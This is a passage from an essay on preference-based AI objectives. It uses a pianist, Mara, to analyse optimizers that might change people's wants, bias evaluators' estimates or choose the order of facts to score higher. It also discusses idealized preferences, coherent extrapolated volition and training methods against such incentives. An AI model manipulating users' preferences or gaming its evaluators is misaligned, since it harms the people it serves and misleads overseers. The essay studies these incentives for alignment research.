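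Both uses of autonomy add a value besides satisfaction. The filter weights two equally strong, equally satisfied wishes differently because of where they came from. The constraint rules out REPLACE, which scores 80, in favour of HELP, which scores 70, so something other than satisfaction must be worth the 10 points.

A preference utilitarian could still adopt the constraint as a precaution. Optimizers may measure satisfaction badly, and people who manipulate others to benefit them are often wrong about what would benefit them. This is a sensible reason to forbid manipulation by any system likely to be built soon. But this reason weakens as the measurements improve, and it gives no grounds for objecting to REPLACE if the total really is higher.

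### Whether the wish not to be manipulated is enough

The preference utilitarian can also reply that no extra value is necessary, because people already want others not to manipulate them. Manipulation frustrates that wish, so it lowers total preference satisfaction.

The reply initially works fairly well in Mara's case. Suppose she also wishes, with strength *m* a year, that nobody manipulate what she wants. HELP satisfies this wish for ten years and scores 70 + 10*m*. If REPLACE leaves the wish in place and frustrates it every year, it scores 80 − 10*m*. The table shows how strong the wish must be for HELP to score higher, depending on what the optimizer does with the wish.

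| What REPLACE does with her wish not to be manipulated | HELP wins if *m* is above |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in place, frustrated | 0.5 |
| Removes it after one year | 0.9 |
| Replaces it after one year with a satisfied wish of equal strength | 5 |
| Replaces it, and her wish to perform, after one month | 170 |

Even a weak wish protects Mara from an optimizer that leaves the wish alone or only removes it. But when the optimizer works in a month, the wish would have to be 17 times as strong as her wish to perform to protect her. If the replacement is twice as strong as the original, no value of *m* is high enough.

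Zinke considers the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. It has no place in the hierarchy, so the optimizer can't get around it by starting at a higher level, and changing it always violates it. But the violation counts as only one frustrated preference, which enough newly satisfied ones can outweigh.

The designer can strengthen the reply by counting Mara's original wish for all ten years, even after the optimizer has removed it. Speed then no longer helps the optimizer. But this brings back the priority for existing preferences that, as Zinke argues, a preference utilitarian cannot justify.

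The reply also covers only people who wish not to be manipulated. A small child has no view about manipulation, and some adults trust a parent, a leader or a machine so completely that they would be glad to let it shape what they want. Most people would think it worse to exploit that trust than to manipulate a suspicious adult who minds. On the preference utilitarian's account, exploiting the trust should be less bad, because it frustrates no wish to be free of manipulation.

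## Replacing actual preferences with informed or idealized ones

An adult who trusts a machine completely doesn't want to be free of its influence, but she might if she understood what it was doing to her. To account for this, a designer could score outcomes by idealized preferences, meaning what people would want under better conditions, such as having full information and reasoning clearly. This is more ambitious than leaving some desires out of the sum or giving them less weight, because the system would optimize for desires that perhaps nobody has.

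### Mistakes in what people want

In one of Heathwood's examples, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so he isn't mistaken about a means to something else. The usual fix is to count only what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Henry Sidgwick discussed a theory of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics*, and it later influenced Rawls.

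Heathwood thinks the theory needs no repair here. As with the haircut device, the sum of the man's actual desires already includes those that eating the pie would frustrate, such as his desire not to feel sick. An optimizer that looks ahead would have a reason to withhold the pie, unless it could make him indifferent to being ill. But the sum doesn't help the trusting adult, because her mistake about the machine may never frustrate anything she later wants.

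### Four procedures

Suppose two of Mara's desires look faulty. Her wish to perform rests partly on the false belief that concert pianists spend most of the year at home. She also wants to see the public humiliation of her first teacher, who told her she would fail.

Harsanyi defended preference autonomy, but he thought we should satisfy people's true preferences rather than their manifest ones. A person's manifest preferences show in her behaviour. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and was in the best state of mind for choosing. A designer who follows him works out what Mara would choose if she were calm and knew how much pianists travel. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, even when they were true preferences. He argued that our duties to others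 rest on goodwill, so goodwill towards Mara could not oblige anyone to help her hurt her teacher.

Brandt's procedure, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is more like a course of treatment, and he called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and nobody tells her what she ought to want. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Whenever Mara felt drawn to the stage, she would picture the airports and hotel rooms as well as the applause. She would also picture her teacher's face during the humiliation. If she still wanted to see the humiliation after that, the wish would be as rational as her love of music under Brandt's definition.

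Better-informed people may want things that are of no use to the people they used to be. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants hard problems to work on, which would do the labourer no good. Railton's 1986 version avoids this by treating the informed self as an advisor. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. An informed Mara might want to play music so difficult that the actual Mara would hate it, but she might want the actual Mara to give concerts for five years and then teach.

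The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had developed further in one another's company. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, where the diamond is. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Mara's wish about her teacher would be left out for the same reason if she would rather not bear grudges.

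Yudkowsky also describes three things that make an extrapolation hard to rely on. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard they would be to explain to her present self. In his proposal, the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's wishes strongly conflict with them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, unlike in majority voting. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

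Humanity probably has no shared wish about Mara's career. But people might well agree that everyone should choose their own career, in which case the AI would protect her choice without making it for her. Yudkowsky himself favoured a few background rules over managing individual lives, though he wanted the AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes on that question too.

### Whether there is one answer

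Brandt's procedure calls for vivid facts, but Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone presents them. To learn how much pianists travel, Mara could read a table of dates, see a photograph of an exhausted colleague or hear a funny story about a missed flight. These might affect her quite differently, and it is hard to say which is neutral.

The order in which people learn things may matter too, as Loeb (1995) argued. Suppose Mara's wish to perform starts at strength 10 and her wish to teach stays at 9. Thinking about hand injuries halves her wish to perform, and thinking about a superb concert adds 6 to it. If she thinks about the injuries first, her wish to perform ends at 11 and she prefers performing. If she thinks about the concert first, it ends at 8 and she prefers teaching, although she has considered the same facts. Repetition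 makes the difference larger. After many rounds of thinking about both, her wish to perform is close to 12 if she last thought about the concert, and close to 6 if she last thought about the injuries.

Some information may also be available only through experience. To compare Amish life with life in a modern city, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like for someone who leads it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers two ways she might find out. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she would experience Amish life as someone who remembered the city, which is not how most Amish people experience it. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Her verdicts might then conflict, and she would need another standpoint from which to choose between them. Sobel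 thinks the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted by Murphy, 1999).

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks what kind of person could make such a comparison. Her argument, as Norlin (1995) explains it in a review, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness. You can try peach and then licorice without changing who you are, but only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

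Even a coherent advisor may lack grounds for her advice. Shemmer imagines that a man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self wants him to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for him to convert for that reason alone. The advisor needs some standard for turning what she wants for herself into what she wants for him, and Railton's formula doesn't provide one. She might even despise him for his ignorance and wish him ill. Requiring her to be benevolent would prevent this, but benevolence means wanting what is good for him, which is what the formula was supposed to define.

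Behavioural economists face a similar problem, because they often treat people's inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover the preferences underneath. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumes an error-free agent inside each person, for which there is no psychological evidence. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is. Even with perfect knowledge, attention and self-control, he might feel more like eating whichever he saw first. His reasoning would contain no mistake, so correcting errors would not reveal which he "really" prefers. Harsanyi's approach may share this weakness, since he thought a person who irrationally wants something bad for him must have conflicting preferences "at some deeper level".

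These objections are strongest against complete idealization. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to a person who knows everything about her options, but not to one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Partial idealization corrects Fred's mistake about the boxes without requiring him to live other people's lives. It also doesn't depend on there being an error-free agent inside him, because he already wants the diamond. The designer still has to decide how much information is enough. Partial idealization also may not remove the effects of order, since these arise for Mara with only two facts to consider.

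*Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by gwern about Sobel's argument, questions the demand that an ideal judge never make a mistake. It argues that no ethical system would meet this demand, because an agent following any of them can face questions it cannot answer. This is a fair reply for a philosopher who can tolerate an occasional error, but it is less reassuring if a machine will act on the judge's answer everywhere.

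A designer could also accept that there is more than one answer. One reader of gwern's essay suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, neither life is better for him. A theory of welfare can leave such cases open, just as the word "bald" has no exact boundary. In Mara's case, the designer would treat performing and teaching as equally acceptable but still reject a life with neither. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, takes a similar approach for humanity, in which the AI would consider all the settled views people might reach on reflection and act on whatever has the most coherent support among them.

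Using informed or idealized preferences is probably the best reply to the objections, but it may leave the AI with little to do, because people's idealized preferences may overlap very little. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about patterns on a randomized grid. Their idealized preferences might agree on little besides food and safety.

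### What happens to the incentive

Suppose the designer extrapolates Mara's wishes before the optimizer acts and then holds the result fixed. Each year's idealized wish has strength 10. The table compares the scores under two possible results with her original scores. It also includes a new policy, TEACH, in which the optimizer steers her into teaching from the start. She teaches well but still wishes she could perform.

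| Policy | Desires she has at the time | Idealized wish: concerts, then teaching | Idealized wish: teaching throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| REPLACE | 80 | −100 | −100 |
| FREEZE | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| TEACH | 0 | 40 | 80 |

REPLACE scores −100 under either idealized wish, because changing what Mara wants no longer changes what the optimizer has to provide. If her informed self would recommend concerts followed by teaching, HELP also beats FREEZE. Idealization gives the designer a reason to count Mara's wish to teach before she has it, but that reason doesn't apply to the wish REPLACE would give her. Carroll and colleagues call such a target a privileged reward, because every outcome is judged by one set of preferences.

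The protection depends on extrapolating from Mara as she was before the optimizer influenced her. If the designer repeated the extrapolation each year, the optimizer could change Mara before the next one. It could give her a wish that no fact would weaken, and that wish would then count as rational under Brandt's procedure.

Coherent extrapolated volition may not be a fixed target either. Yudkowsky allows it to change as humanity makes further decisions and wants it to account for what people in the future will value. But the AI's own actions would be among the main influences on that future. He wrote in 2004 that he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

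### Influencing the estimate

Even if the target is fixed, someone has to estimate it. In a mailing-list message, *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the AI as a process that defines itself as an approximation to what humanity wants. An optimizer that aimed at the real target would benefit from an accurate estimate. If the designer instead scores the optimizer on its current estimate, it scores higher by making that estimate easier to satisfy.

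Suppose an evaluator scores Mara's ten years afterwards. After REPLACE, Mara is calm, well informed and content, which the evaluator takes as evidence that her idealized self would have wanted just what she has. Let *q* be the probability the evaluator gives to this. REPLACE scores 100 if it is true and −100 if it is false, so its expected score is

100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 200*q* − 100

This is higher than HELP's 70 if *q* is above 0.85. An evaluator who knew exactly what the optimizer had done would not be persuaded, because the optimizer would have made Mara content whatever her idealized self wanted. But this requires much the same precise knowledge of a system's policy that Lang and colleagues called unrealistic to expect of evaluators.

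The optimizer could also leave Mara alone and influence the extrapolation. Ten facts can be presented in 3,628,800 orders, and each order may produce a different idealized Mara. If the optimizer runs the simulation and chooses the order, it can look for an idealized Mara who wants only what the actual Mara already has. If it finds one, it would score 100 without doing anything for her. This is REPLACE carried out on a simulation, using only true facts and sound reasoning.

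The designer could prevent this by crediting the optimizer only for outcomes that satisfy the idealized wishes produced by every reasonable order, so that it gains nothing by picking a convenient order. This uses the reply that several answers may be acceptable, but someone other than the optimizer has to decide which orders are reasonable.

### Serving people who never exist

The last column of the table shows that idealizing preferences can also favour a life the actual person doesn't want. If Mara's idealized self would want to teach throughout, TEACH scores 80, even though the actual Mara spends ten years wishing she were somewhere else. Heathwood quotes a milder example from James Griffin, who might love caviar if he had learned to appreciate it. Giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste.

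Railton's advisor should usually notice this, since she considers the actual person's situation. But she also wants Mara to have certain desires. An optimizer scored on whether Mara has the recommended desires would therefore have a new incentive to change her. It could raise its score by making her want to teach, perhaps by playing recordings while she slept, though no longer by giving her whatever desire was easiest to satisfy. The designer could score only what happens to Mara, not what she wants, but this would bring back the caviar problem.

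Rosati raises the related worry that a person may have no reason to listen to her advisor. Someone without much empathy may not care what a more empathetic version of herself would want for her. Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. This is a good answer for someone who wishes she were kinder, because her advisor speaks for something she already wants, but it gives no reason to impose the advisor's wishes on someone without that ideal.

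Yudkowsky's main safeguard is to make it easier for extrapolated selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. In Mara's case, the rule might let her informed self warn against a career that would ruin her hands, but not push her into teaching. Yudkowsky soon came to regard his rules about influence as optional, because they might make a poor first version of the design too hard to replace.

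Shemmer suggests that the advisor should recommend only what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, which requires that someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification. Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers. He thinks they should not extrapolate the wishes of a friend, Fred, beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. But Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI should simply obey in the same way, because carrying out a dangerous wish after Fred has dismissed a warning might kill him.

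The stricter limit would rule out TEACH if Mara heard the case for teaching and still wanted to perform. It would protect her much better than it would protect the trusting adult, who agrees with whatever the machine tells her.

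## Whether idealization brings substantive values back in

A designer could protect the trusting adult by asking what she would want if she trusted machines less, but the designer would then be deciding how much trust is too much. If an idealizing procedure requires many such decisions, preference satisfaction loses much of its appeal as an objective.

### Thin and thick conditions

A thin idealization corrects only mistakes of fact and logic, while a thick one also requires the person to be calm, humane, mature or free from manipulation.

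A thin idealization may not remove Mara's wish to see her first teacher humiliated, and an optimizer could still influence what she wants by choosing the order in which she learns the facts. A thick idealization can remove the cruel wish, but only because someone has already decided that cruelty is a defect. The standard of what counts as "mature" also depends on values. A devout family may think that a daughter matures by accepting their faith, while her friends think she matures by leaving it.

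Some thick conditions are hardly controversial, so the choice is less stark than this suggests. Nearly everyone would rather be judged by what they want when sober than when drunk. But a designer also has to choose settings that reasonable people disagree about.

| Setting | One reasonable choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts that bear on this wish | Everything, including how each life feels from the inside |
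| Order | The order in which she would normally learn the facts | Many orders, with the results averaged |
| Time | A month | Until her views stop changing |
| Emotions | Calm | Vivid sympathy with everyone affected |
| Agreement | Hers alone | Hers and that of the people close to her |

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two cases that call for opposite emotional settings. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though donating the money would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would donate it. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bear to, but he would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately. A designer who chose vividness for everyone might let Ernesto die, while choosing dispassion for everyone might lead Denny to buy the piano.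 To choose the right setting for each man, she would already have to know which decision was better.

The same setting can reverse the ranking of Mara's options. Suppose she would want concerts followed by teaching if she reflected calmly, but would want to teach throughout if she vividly pictured the hotel rooms. She knows the same facts in both cases. On the calm setting, HELP scores 70 and TEACH, which steers her into teaching from the start, scores 40. On the vivid setting, TEACH scores 80 and HELP scores 40.

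### Whether there is a reason to idealize

Subjectivists about welfare hold that something is good for a person because she wants it. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that they have no principled reason to replace her actual wants with idealized ones. He compares idealizing to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would achieve nothing. Similarly, improving someone's judgment makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good for her, but subjectivists deny that there is.

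Defenders of idealization could reply that idealized wants simply give better answers. Enoch objects that the idealization is ad hoc unless the theory has some further reason in its favour. They could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that value is independent of what they want. He allows one defence, which is to admit that ordinary thinking about value rests on a mistake and to offer idealized wants as a replacement. Enoch concedes a lot here, since several leading subjectivists present their theories in this way.

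In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) gives a reason to idealize that he thinks Enoch missed. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. Idealization gives her an accurate impression, so she desires the actual option. Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer, and can run the test without knowing which flavour is which.

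This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports only a thin idealization. It explains why Mara should know what touring is like before anyone relies on her wish to tour, but not why she should be free of malice, since she might imagine her teacher's humiliation with perfect accuracy and want it even more. It also doesn't exclude the wish that REPLACE gives her, because after nine years in the music shop she knows exactly what she is getting. Varying the order of the flavours works because one taste soon fades, whereas learning about hand injuries may permanently change how someone responds to hearing about a concert. Sobel acknowledges that his reply doesn't answer other serious criticisms, including his own doubt that anyone could have an accurate impression of every life open to her. Enoch didn't accept the reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

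Carlsmith had long been drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. He suspects that much of its appeal comes from easy cases. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Correcting this mistake only helps Alfred see that he isn't getting what he already wants. Carlsmith thinks this is the only one of his eight introductory cases that fits this pattern. Most of the others require someone to decide which of a person's conflicting attitudes should take priority.

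He also doubts that a fully informed self would be recognizable. Holding that much information might take a brain the size of a galaxy, so he imagines a "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrors that bounce light around in patterns, carrying out a computation that is probably not conscious and that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't check this against an independent truth about value, because on this view there isn't one. He has no other way to tell whether his informed self has seen something precious or has just come to have values alien to his own.

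Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing a falsehood or an error in logic. If an altruist's idealization includes reading it, her idealized self will be an egoist and will think the book opened her eyes. If the idealization leaves the book out, her idealized self will remain an altruist and may think the book is brainwashing. Requiring that she have all relevant information doesn't settle which idealization is correct.

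### Separating wants from errors

Even a thin idealization has to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't draw this distinction from her behaviour alone.

Write π for everything a person would do in every situation. Let *R* be a reward function, which represents her wants by giving a number to each thing she might do in each situation. Let *p* be her planner, the process that turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Then

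*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly still has to work out both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose Mara practises every day but cancels nine out of ten auditions because of stage fright. The following explanations all fit her behaviour.

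| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To perform | Sensibly, except when stage fright stops her |
| Nothing | The same way whatever she wants |
| Each thing she does, including cancelling | Perfectly |
| Not to perform | Against her own wants, except when stage fright makes her cancel |

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Mara's behaviour has to contain at least about as much information as the behaviour itself. The second and third explanations add almost nothing to that minimum, so they are among the simplest possible. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because reversing the sign of the wants and the way the planner treats them turns one into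 the other. So simplicity can't even show whether Mara wants to perform or wants not to.

The result holds for programming languages that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary ones presumably can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the first explanation is more complex than the second and third. It would have to specify how strong each of Mara's biases is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

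In practice, researchers add an assumption. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × *U*(*c*))

Here *U*(*c*) is how much the person wants the option and β is how reliably she chooses what she wants most. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this model allows for random errors but not systematic ones. Mara cancels nine times as often as she attends, so the formula implies that she wants to cancel more than to attend, by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β. A system that relied on the formula would help her avoid auditions.

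If we ask Mara whether stage fright is a mistake, someone still has to decide how far to trust her answer, because answering is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

Looking inside the person might help more. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She might want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she might want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read its steps might be able to tell which outcome she wants. They would still have to know what each step in her brain represents.

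None of this shows that a designer needs a complete theory of the good life. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. For Mara, it may be enough to assume that people usually pursue what they want and that fear often gets in the way. These assumptions are about how people make mistakes, not about whether performing is better than teaching. But the designer has to supply them, because they can't be learned from any amount of observation.

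If the system correctly infers that Mara wants to perform but pursues this badly, it also has a new incentive to take over her decisions, because doing so can raise its score. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a system would gain by overriding an imperfectly rational person's behaviour, if only to make her pursue her own wants perfectly. They note that their formal model doesn't yet include anything like mental integrity or self-determination.

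### How long a description of human values has to be

Yudkowsky argues that human values have no short description. People care about friendship, fairness, freedom, novelty, humour and much else, and no simple principle generates them all. Leaving out even one value could be disastrous if a powerful optimizer pursued the others. In his example, an optimizer that understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect experience, endlessly repeated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar arguments from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics.

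This is a strong objection to writing a list of goods by hand, and at first it favours idealization. An objective doesn't have to contain people's values if it can point to the people and to a procedure for finding out what they value. Similarly, a shelf mark can pick out one book from a million with the information in twenty yes-or-no answers, though the book may be half a million characters long. The short phrase "what these people would want after careful reflection" might likewise identify something very complex.

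But some of the complexity returns in the settings. If each of the five settings in the table had four reasonable choices, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 procedures, and ten yes-or-no answers would pick out one. Specifying the order of ten facts would take about 22 more. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the book, so the pointing reply is right that an objective can be much shorter than the values it locates. But the settings still aren't neutral, because a single yes-or-no choice between calm and vivid reflection decides whether the optimizer helps Mara perform or steers her into teaching.

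Some settings also look shorter than they are. "Unmanipulated" can be stated in one word only because readers already know roughly what it covers. A machine could learn the word from how people use it, which is another form of pointing. That would work in clear cases such as Elsa and her cult, but it would help less with Finley, whose obsession with jazz came from a recommender, because people may disagree about whether that was manipulation.

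The comparison with a library also assumes that Mara already has a settled view, even if she hasn't yet put it into words. Reflection may find such a view, but if she doesn't have one, the procedure partly creates the view it was supposed to find.

The settings would matter less if most reasonable procedures gave the same result. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online discussion, includes a defence of this hope, described there as a "path-independent attractor-well". The defence is that human brains are very similar, people have already converged a good deal on morality, and many conflicts disappear if there are enough resources for people to live in different ways. These are reasonable grounds for expecting agreement on some basic protections, but weaker grounds for expecting one answer about Mara's career. An optimizer free to choose the settings would also look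 for the unusual ones that gave it an easy target.

### Letting people choose how to reflect

A designer might avoid choosing the settings by asking people how they want to reflect. Carlsmith considers using people's actual views on this, and using the views they would hold if idealized.

Using people's actual views about how to reflect isn't circular. Before the optimizer does anything, Mara could say that she wants to think calmly for a month with a friend who will argue with her. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to do, and it is unclear why a view about how to reflect should outrank everything else Mara cares about. If her chosen procedure led to the conclusion that she should give up music, she might reasonably decide that she had chosen the wrong procedure. Some people would also choose badly by almost anyone's standards, for instance by locking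 in their present beliefs and refusing to hear anything more. The trusting adult would ask the optimizer to guide her reflection, which would let it choose the settings.

Using idealized views avoids these problems but is circular, because the designer needs an idealization to find out which idealization people would choose. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to choose one by voting with the best method. The designer could instead accept any procedure that people would endorse after going through it. But far too many procedures would pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

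Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of a person thought about each step for a thousand years, she could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake. Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying to approximate an idealized self forever, and at some point must decide for themselves who to be. They can still treat what a better-informed self would say as advice and give it as much weight as they choose.

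That is sensible guidance for a person but awkward for an optimizer, which needs something to score. The least bad option is probably to use people's actual views about how to reflect, recorded before the system has influenced them, with a few limits that the designer imposes openly. One limit might forbid the system to guide a person's reflection, even if the person asks it to. This avoids the circularity, but the limits come from the designer's own values.

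### Starting from something other than preferences

If every repair brings in values from outside, a designer might do better to start with values. But alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people value, seldom defines them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. They searched for work citing four influential papers, three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback, so the sample may overstate how much the field relies on preferences.

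The questions that Smart and colleagues asked of each paper are useful to a designer, whatever the sample's faults. One is whether there is a single value, such as pleasure, or several that can't be measured on a common scale. If love and knowledge have no common scale, an instruction to maximize their total has no clear meaning, and the designer has to say what the system should do when they conflict.

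Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that idealizing preferences, whether by correcting for bias, addiction or missing information, relies on judgments from outside the preferences themselves, including what counts as full information. They add that even collecting preferences requires some theory of value. Nobody can ask a person about every possible comparison, so the questioner has to choose ones that would reveal, say, that she values integrity. Choices between honesty and kindness might reveal this, but to pick them the questioner must already have an idea of what integrity is.

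Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about things and distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The comparison is only partly convincing, because classifying someone's scrolling as an addiction, and not as a way of staying close to her friends, already involves judging what she is doing. They would distinguish real changes of value from drift partly by whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, so they would also need to specify the conditions under which she reflects. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

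Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor foundation for a system with a broad remit, because they shift with time and context and people construct them from reasons and values. They propose that each AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people with a stake in that role agree on the standards. A standard for career advisers might require them to tell clients the truth and forbid them from secretly changing anyone's ambitions. REPLACE would violate this standard however many points it scored. People who disagree about religion or the value of a musical career could still agree on the standard, which is an advantage over trying to merge everyone's preferences.

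The designer would then have to specify who has a stake, what to do when they can't agree, and what makes an agreement count. An agreement among people whom the system has already manipulated would be worth little, so negotiation would need conditions just as reflection did. The role also has to be narrow enough for a standard to cover it. A career adviser's standard can be short because an adviser does only a few things for a client. An optimizer that could reshape Mara's whole life for ten years would need a standard covering nearly everything that matters to her, which would be almost as hard to write as a list of goods.

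## Training a system without the incentive to change preferences

A designer who can't write a standard covering everything that matters to Mara could instead leave the objective imperfect and train the system so that it gains nothing by changing what Mara wants. Researchers have tried to do this by shortening how far ahead the system plans, by withholding credit for reward that comes through changed preferences, and by penalizing or capping the changes themselves. Some people expect Russell's proposal, to keep the system uncertain about what people want, to have the same effect.

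### Shorter horizons

A system's horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when it chooses an action. REPLACE outscores HELP only over more than five years, so an optimizer with a horizon of five years or less has no reason to prefer it. A short horizon also rules out slow influence, because training can't reward a plan that takes longer than the horizon. The risk grows with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that influence always increases reward over a long enough horizon if the changed preferences yield more reward on average.

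How short the horizon must be depends on the optimizer's power. If it could change Mara's wish in a month instead of a year, REPLACE would overtake HELP after only five months. A horizon of less than five months would also remove much of the help's value, since the optimizer would have no reason to get Mara practising for a debut two years away.

Even a one-step horizon leaves some influence in place. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy under it makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. Their example is clickbait, which attracts more engagement today than a sound article but leaves the user disillusioned and less engaged afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives 3 units of engagement when shown clickbait and 2 when shown an article, while a disillusioned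 user gives 1 and 0. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait and scores 12 over ten rounds, whereas showing only articles would score 20. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to capture the later loss of engagement may also be long enough to make something like REPLACE worthwhile.

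For a chatbot, one step may be a whole reply, which can be enough to change a user's mind. If the user rates the reply after reading it, the rating already reflects that change. Suppose Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories but would stop minding once he believed them. If a reply converted him, he would rate it as a believer, so the system could be rewarded for converting him even with a horizon of one step.

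### Short-sighted learners that act as if they planned

A designer can also set a short horizon and still get a system that behaves as if it had a long one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in which a learner can cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Cooperation stands in for any action that changes users now so that they are easier to serve later. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

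Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the procedure copied them. No single learner looked ahead, but cooperation often became common in large populations.

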